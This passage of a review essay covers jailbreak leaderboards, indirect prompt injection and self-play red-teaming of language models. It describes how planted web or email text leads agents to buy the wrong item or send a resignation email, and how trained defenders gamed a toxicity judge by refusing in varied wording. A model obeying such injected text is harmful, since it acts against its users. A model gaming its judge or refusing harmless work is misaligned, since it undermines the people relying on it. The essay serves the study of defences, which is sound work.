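In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading commercial models against jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It ran 1,500 attacks on each model, of which 1,000 were assembled randomly and 500 with help from experts. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

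| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The costs in the last two rows are statistical lower bounds because the search found nothing. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices. It also says that a model without a universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

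The problem of rare failures that Uesato and colleagues studied also applies here. With no successes in 1,000 random trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Timm and colleagues' building blocks can form more than 100 million attacks. If the random trials represented all of these fairly, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without any appearing in the sample. The 500 expert-guided attacks make such a large number less likely, because experts were far better than chance at finding jailbreaks in the two weaker models.

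The leaderboard also leaves out the kind of attack that defeated the defended Go programs. Timm and colleagues excluded "dynamic" methods, which repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack based on the results, as Zou and colleagues' suffix search does. They postponed these methods to later editions because they are often more complex and expensive. The two strongest models have therefore passed a test like the one the retrained runner faced against its old adversary, though with a much wider variety of attacks. Gleave and Pelrine, who had trained attackers against fixed victims in Go, helped direct the leaderboard project, but its first edition did not include that kind of training.

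The Cognitive Revolution's notes on its 2026 interview with Gleave give a rough idea of how long more persistent attackers need to break a model. According to the notes, a determined expert needs weeks for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them.

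The leaderboard results do not suggest that more capable models are automatically more robust. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more. Gleave explains this partly by saying that developers started with biology and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. On this account, differences between models and between areas reflect where companies have made an effort.

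Good behaviour in ordinary use also did not reliably predict behaviour under attack. The models refused almost every request that openly stated a harmful purpose, but once jailbroken they answered such requests almost as readily as requests that hid their purpose.

A capable model's failures may also have more serious consequences. Some earlier research found that models became less accurate once jailbroken, in one case by as much as 92%, a loss known as the "jailbreak tax". According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, more recent work at Anthropic found almost no such loss in newer models, and Gleave advises against relying on the jailbreak tax for safety.

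Later figures come from Gray Swan, a company co-founded by Zico Kolter, who helped develop the suffix attack. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards fail in a single attempt. In November 2026, it put this chance at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it gave 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because a single failure is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak. An attacker can also keep trying, and if attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would grow to about 50% after 50 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

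### Why similar results need not mean influence

Defences fail against new attacks partly because the defender has to settle on a fixed system before the attacker searches it for remaining faults. The same is true of locks and web browsers. Anyone familiar with security would therefore expect a retrained victim to lose to a new adversary, and teams can easily reach that result separately.

Training also rewards neural networks for using any pattern that works on their training data, including patterns that an attacker can easily imitate or change. Gleave and colleagues suggested that their runner relied on such patterns when it faced a normal blocker, and cited a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues that had made the same argument about image classifiers. Wallace and colleagues found the same weakness in language models that treated the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Retraining can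 teach a network to ignore one misleading pattern but leave it relying on others.

Image researchers had already met both problems. For years they had proposed defences that later attacks broke. They had also found that larger networks and more data made classifiers more robust, though studies in 2023 and 2024 concluded that scale alone was not a full solution. A language-model researcher who knew only this work would have predicted most of the results in this comparison. The agreement between Go and language models is therefore very weak evidence that one field learned from the other.

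The language-model results also differ from what the Go results would have suggested. Adversarial training greatly reduced the success of new suffix attacks on language-model classifiers, at least at the strengths tested, while new adversaries beat the retrained robots and Go programs most of the time. This may be partly because the suffix attacker could change only ten tokens, whereas a Go adversary chooses all its moves and can prepare a trap over a whole game. The 5% success rate on spam messages and the 91% win rate at Go are also hard to compare, because the tasks are not equally difficult.

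Developers of chatbots also have defences that KataGo lacks. A chatbot can refuse a request, whereas KataGo would lose the game if it refused to play. Developers can put separate filters on the user's request, the model's reasoning and its answer. Gleave now thinks defenders can win in some cases. If he could have only one layer of defence, he would monitor the model's reasoning. He observes that a jailbroken model usually still writes out the harmful thing it is about to do, so a monitor has a chance to stop it.

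## Attacks on language-model agents and joint training of attacker and defender

A person who wants to jailbreak a chatbot usually types to it directly. Language models now also browse websites, read email and buy things for their users, so outsiders can affect a model by changing what it will find. Their position is much like that of the simulated blocker, which could affect the runner only by moving around in their shared environment.

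### Prompt injection in a shared environment

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of these attacks in *Not what you've signed up for*. They called them indirect prompt injections because most people had until then assumed that the attacker was the user. An attacker can place text on a public web page that a search later retrieves, or send it in an email that an assistant reads automatically. The attacker may aim to steal a user's data, spread scams or malware, distort a summary or make an application unusable. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they are evidence that such attacks could work in early 2023, but they did not measure how often the attacks succeeded.

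Suppose a shopper asks an agent to order the cheapest 1.5-litre kettle. A seller with a more expensive kettle adds a sentence to its product page telling shopping agents to choose that kettle. The agent reads the page while comparing prices, follows the instruction and orders the more expensive kettle.

The seller controls only its own page and cannot edit the shopper's request, the other sellers' pages or the data inside the agent's software. Let O(s) be what the agent sees when the world is in state s. An observation perturbation leaves the world in state s but shows the agent O(s) + η. The seller instead changes the world to state s′, and the agent sees O(s′), an accurate view of the altered page. Gleave and colleagues based their threat model on the same restriction. A sentence the seller writes by hand is still not an adversarial policy, because nobody has trained it against the agent.

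The masking test from the robot experiments has a counterpart here. If the agent chose correctly with an ordinary page in place of the seller's, the text on the seller's page must have caused the error. Masking is a poor defence in both cases, because the masked runner did worse against a normal blocker, and an agent that cannot read sellers' pages cannot compare their prices.

### Text that works as an instruction

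The blocker's posture had no meaning for the runner but happened to produce bad actions in one particular network, and the adversary needed long training to find it. The seller can write its sentence in a minute, because developers train language models to follow written instructions, and the agent receives the shopper's request and the seller's page as the same kind of text. Greshake and colleagues say this blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compare reading untrusted text to running an unknown program. They add that prompt injection takes less technical skill, money and knowledge of the model than earlier attacks on machine learning systems.

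The shopping agent therefore fails differently from the runner, which lost its balance. It fills in the order form correctly but buys the wrong kettle. The attacker can also choose the result, whereas the blocker could only make the runner lose. Greshake and colleagues expected that attackers might need only to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. If so, a more capable agent would also be better at doing what an attacker wants.

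Defenders have to decide which sentences the agent should obey. The agent should believe the page about the kettle's price, and perhaps follow its advice to order a different plug for use abroad, but ignore the sentence addressed to shopping agents. This problem doesn't arise for a reinforcement-learning runner, because nothing its opponent does counts as a request.

Greshake and colleagues arrived at this threat model through computer security, where planting something for a program to pick up later is a familiar attack. They adapted their list of threats from existing classifications of cyberattacks, and they compared prompt injection with hidden backdoors in language models and with hijacking a model for another purpose. The threat model for agents thus came to resemble the one for adversarial policies independently of the work on robots and Go.

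### Attackers trained against a browser agent

The resemblance to adversarial policies is closer when developers train the attacker. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a language model looks at pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against this agent before outsiders do.

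OpenAI's attacker is itself a language model. While it reasons, it can send a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection and retry several times before submitting a final version. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning. Casper and colleagues gave their football attackers a similar advantage in 2022 by showing them the victim's activations.

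OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack may require the agent to complete a long series of steps, such as those needed for a bank transaction, and only the end of the series shows whether the attack worked. The robot adversaries also received their only reward at the end of an episode, but they had to choose a movement at every step, whereas an injected text stays fixed while the agent carries out the steps. OpenAI's attacker does most of its planning beforehand, in the simulator. The company also expected the attacker to improve as language models improve, and to resemble human attackers, who try something, see what happens and adapt.

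According to OpenAI, the attacker led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent found a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the discovered attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company gives no success rates for either version, so readers cannot tell how much the training helped. It also cites no earlier research, as is usual in a company post.

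OpenAI does not expect to solve prompt injection completely and compares it to scams aimed at people. In Fortune (2025), Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, presents automated red teaming, reinforcement learning and rapid fixes as ways to stay ahead of attackers.

### Joint training as a two-player game

OpenAI's routine of attacking the agent, retraining it and attacking again is a slow version of a game in which both players learn. Pinto and colleagues had already trained simulated robots this way in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). One network controlled the robot and another applied forces that disturbed it. The two networks took turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trained. The resulting policies coped better with changes in mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues used the adversary to make the robot more robust, whereas Gleave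 and colleagues wanted to find out whether an attacker could beat an agent that had already been trained.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. Let σ be the attacker, which writes a prompt x, and π the defender, which writes an answer y. A judge gives the answer a score r(x, y), which is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. A plain refusal scores 0. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it:

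min over σ, max over π, of E[r(x, y)].

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. Suppose it gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's average score at −1. At equilibrium neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the average must already be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

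The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, since "safe" means that the judge scores the answer at 0 or above. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, while chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a defender's answers to some prompt were unsafe and scored -1 40% of the time, and scored 1 otherwise, its average score on that prompt would be 0.2. An attacker that could get the average down to 0 with a different prompt would have no reason to switch to this one, so the defender could be part of an equilibrium and still give unsafe answers.

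The proof has a more serious gap. It relies on the defender's option to refuse every request, which would make a chatbot useless. Liu and colleagues therefore add a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and state that the guarantee still holds. But refusing everything breaks this rule, so the proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one safely. The argument works again if such a defender is possible, but jailbreak research has not yet settled whether one can be built.

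In practice, a single model plays both attacker and defender, and each training update combines its experience in the two roles. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and it is also rewarded if the defender refuses a harmless one.

### Why training stops short of an equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will find one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose the attacker has two styles of attack, A and B, and the defender can guard against only one of them without refusing too many harmless requests. If the defender guards against A, the attacker learns B. The defender then learns to guard against B, and the attacker goes back to A. Each newly trained player beats its latest opponent, but neither side makes progress. The equilibrium is for both to choose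 at random with even odds, as in the foe's room of the 2017 gridworld, but players that respond only to their latest opponent can keep cycling forever without reaching it.

One remedy is to keep the old opponents. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) store a growing population of attackers and another of defenders. In each iteration they play the two populations against each other, record the results in a table, and calculate how often each stored model should play for the two sides to be in equilibrium. They then train a new attacker against the stored defenders in those proportions, and a new defender against the stored attackers in the same way, and add both to the populations. Conversations last three rounds, and a model trained on human judgements scores the toxicity of each answer. Ma and colleagues call this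 the Red Teaming Game.

Ma and colleagues measured the distance from equilibrium by exploitability, the total that the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed the same. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium, and in their experiment it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 after 15 iterations. They take this as a sign that the method had found the equilibrium, but their proof covers only the limit of endless training. Training can also miss the best response, which makes the true exploitability higher than the measured value. At the end, the attackers still succeeded in about 10% of the later rounds of conversation.

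The experiment shows why training against a fixed opponent works poorly. In the table, a positive toxicity score means the defender's answers were harmful on average.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed defender | The fixed defender | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | Jointly trained | −6.90 |
| The fixed attacker | Trained against a fixed attacker | −9.65 |
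| Jointly trained | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |

Each model trained against a fixed opponent beat that opponent but lost to a jointly trained one. The retrained robots had failed in the same way.

The scores deserve some caution. Ma and colleagues found that their toxicity model rated a few invented news headlines about Donald Trump as harmful, while Perspective, a widely used detector of abusive comments, did not flag them. The defenders also learned that the judge scored refusals well, and they often began their refusals with the same stock phrase. When the researchers tried to filter out refusals by their wording, the defenders learned to refuse in other ways.

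Liu and colleagues checked their results with judges not used in training. They also compared joint training with training an attacker against a fixed defender, an approach similar to that of Perez and colleagues. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under joint training. Hong and colleagues had identified an unchanging victim as one cause of repetition. Joint training removes that cause because the defender learns to block whatever worked last.

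The training improved safety, but unevenly. The largest reported improvement, 95%, was on plainly worded harmful requests, to which Llama 3.1 had given harmful answers only 6.3% of the time before the training. In a harder test, Liu and colleagues attacked three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns and was not used in the training.

| Model | Success rate before joint training | Success rate after |
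|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 76% | 66% |

The test used 50 harmful requests, so the difference in the middle row is four requests. By the end of training, the defender gave harmless answers to its own attacker nearly 100% of the time. But an attacker it had not trained against still succeeded on most requests, so the trained models were far from the theorem's equilibrium, in which no prompt would work.

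### The sources of joint training

Liu and colleagues cite neither Gleave and colleagues nor Pinto and colleagues. They cite Nash's 1950 paper on equilibrium and von Neumann and Morgenstern's textbook for the theory, work on self-play between language models for the method, and red-teaming research for attacks, including papers by Perez, Casper, Hong, Samvelyan and their respective colleagues. They also cite the scaling study by Howe and colleagues, which Gleave advised, so their reference list links indirectly to research on adversarial policies.

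The missing reference to Pinto and colleagues is the more surprising of the two, because their robot experiment was also a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender that learn together. Liu and colleagues probably knew of the experiment, since Natasha Jaques, one of the project's two supervisors, had co-led a 2020 paper on training agents with an adversary that designs their environments. Her co-lead, Michael Dennis, was also a co-author of both adversarial-policy papers. Liu and colleagues may have considered robots too remote from chatbots to mention, as Casper seems to have done in 2023.

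Ma and colleagues credit their method to work on solving games. It extends policy-space response oracles, a 2017 technique for training populations of game-playing agents, and their convergence proof relies on fictitious play, in which each player responds to its opponent's past behaviour. They also reused a file of code from OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games. These borrowings connect red teaming with research on how agents learn to play well against each other. The paper's review of related work discusses only language models, and work on making a trained agent fail has no visible influence on the method.

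Liu and colleagues name Marc Lanctot, who led the 2017 paper on policy-space response oracles, in their acknowledgements. The two projects are therefore both connected to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field from which Gleave and colleagues took their two-player framework and victim agents.

### Language models that attack game-playing agents

Language models have also begun to influence attacks on reinforcement learning agents. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help train adversarial policies against simulated robots and self-driving cars. The attacker could see the victim's observations but had no access to the victim's network, and it could influence the victim only through its own actions.

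Gleave and colleagues had rewarded their adversaries only for winning, but Jiang and colleagues wanted a reward that would guide the attacker towards a particular victim's weaknesses. They gave GPT-4o a description of the game, had it write four candidate reward functions, and briefly trained an attacker with each. GPT-4o then used the training records to choose the best candidate and wrote four more. The process settled within four rounds and took 32 calls to the model.

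A second program identified the moments at which a random action by the victim would do the most damage. In "You Shall Not Pass", random actions at these moments raised the victim's failure rate from 52% to 79%, while the same number at arbitrary moments raised it to 57%. Timing had also mattered in Kos and Song's Pong attacks. Jiang and colleagues then gave their attackers extra reward at these moments for changing the victim's behavior a lot by changing what it saw only a little. Attacks on images also seek large effects from small changes, but here the attacker had to make those changes by moving its own body.

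Jiang and colleagues compared their complete method with their own rerun of the one from 2019.

| Game | 2019 method, rerun in 2025 | With rewards from GPT-4o | Win rates reported for the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 85% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 91% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 65% | 45% to 88%, depending on the victim |
| Highway merge | 33% | 60% | Not tested |

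The new method beat the rerun in every game, but in the robot games it did about as well as Gleave and colleagues originally reported. Different victims or shorter training may explain why the rerun did so much worse. The sumo reward function also rewarded the attacker for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent, all of which an ordinary wrestler should do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better wrestling, whereas the 2019 adversaries won without wrestling well.

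Jiang and colleagues cite the 2019 paper and two later papers on adversarial policies by Wenbo Guo and his co-authors, and they use the method from one of Guo's papers as another baseline. They cite no research on jailbreaks or red teaming, although Guo had since moved into that field. They used GPT-4o to write and compare reward functions, and their method does not depend on how language models themselves fail.
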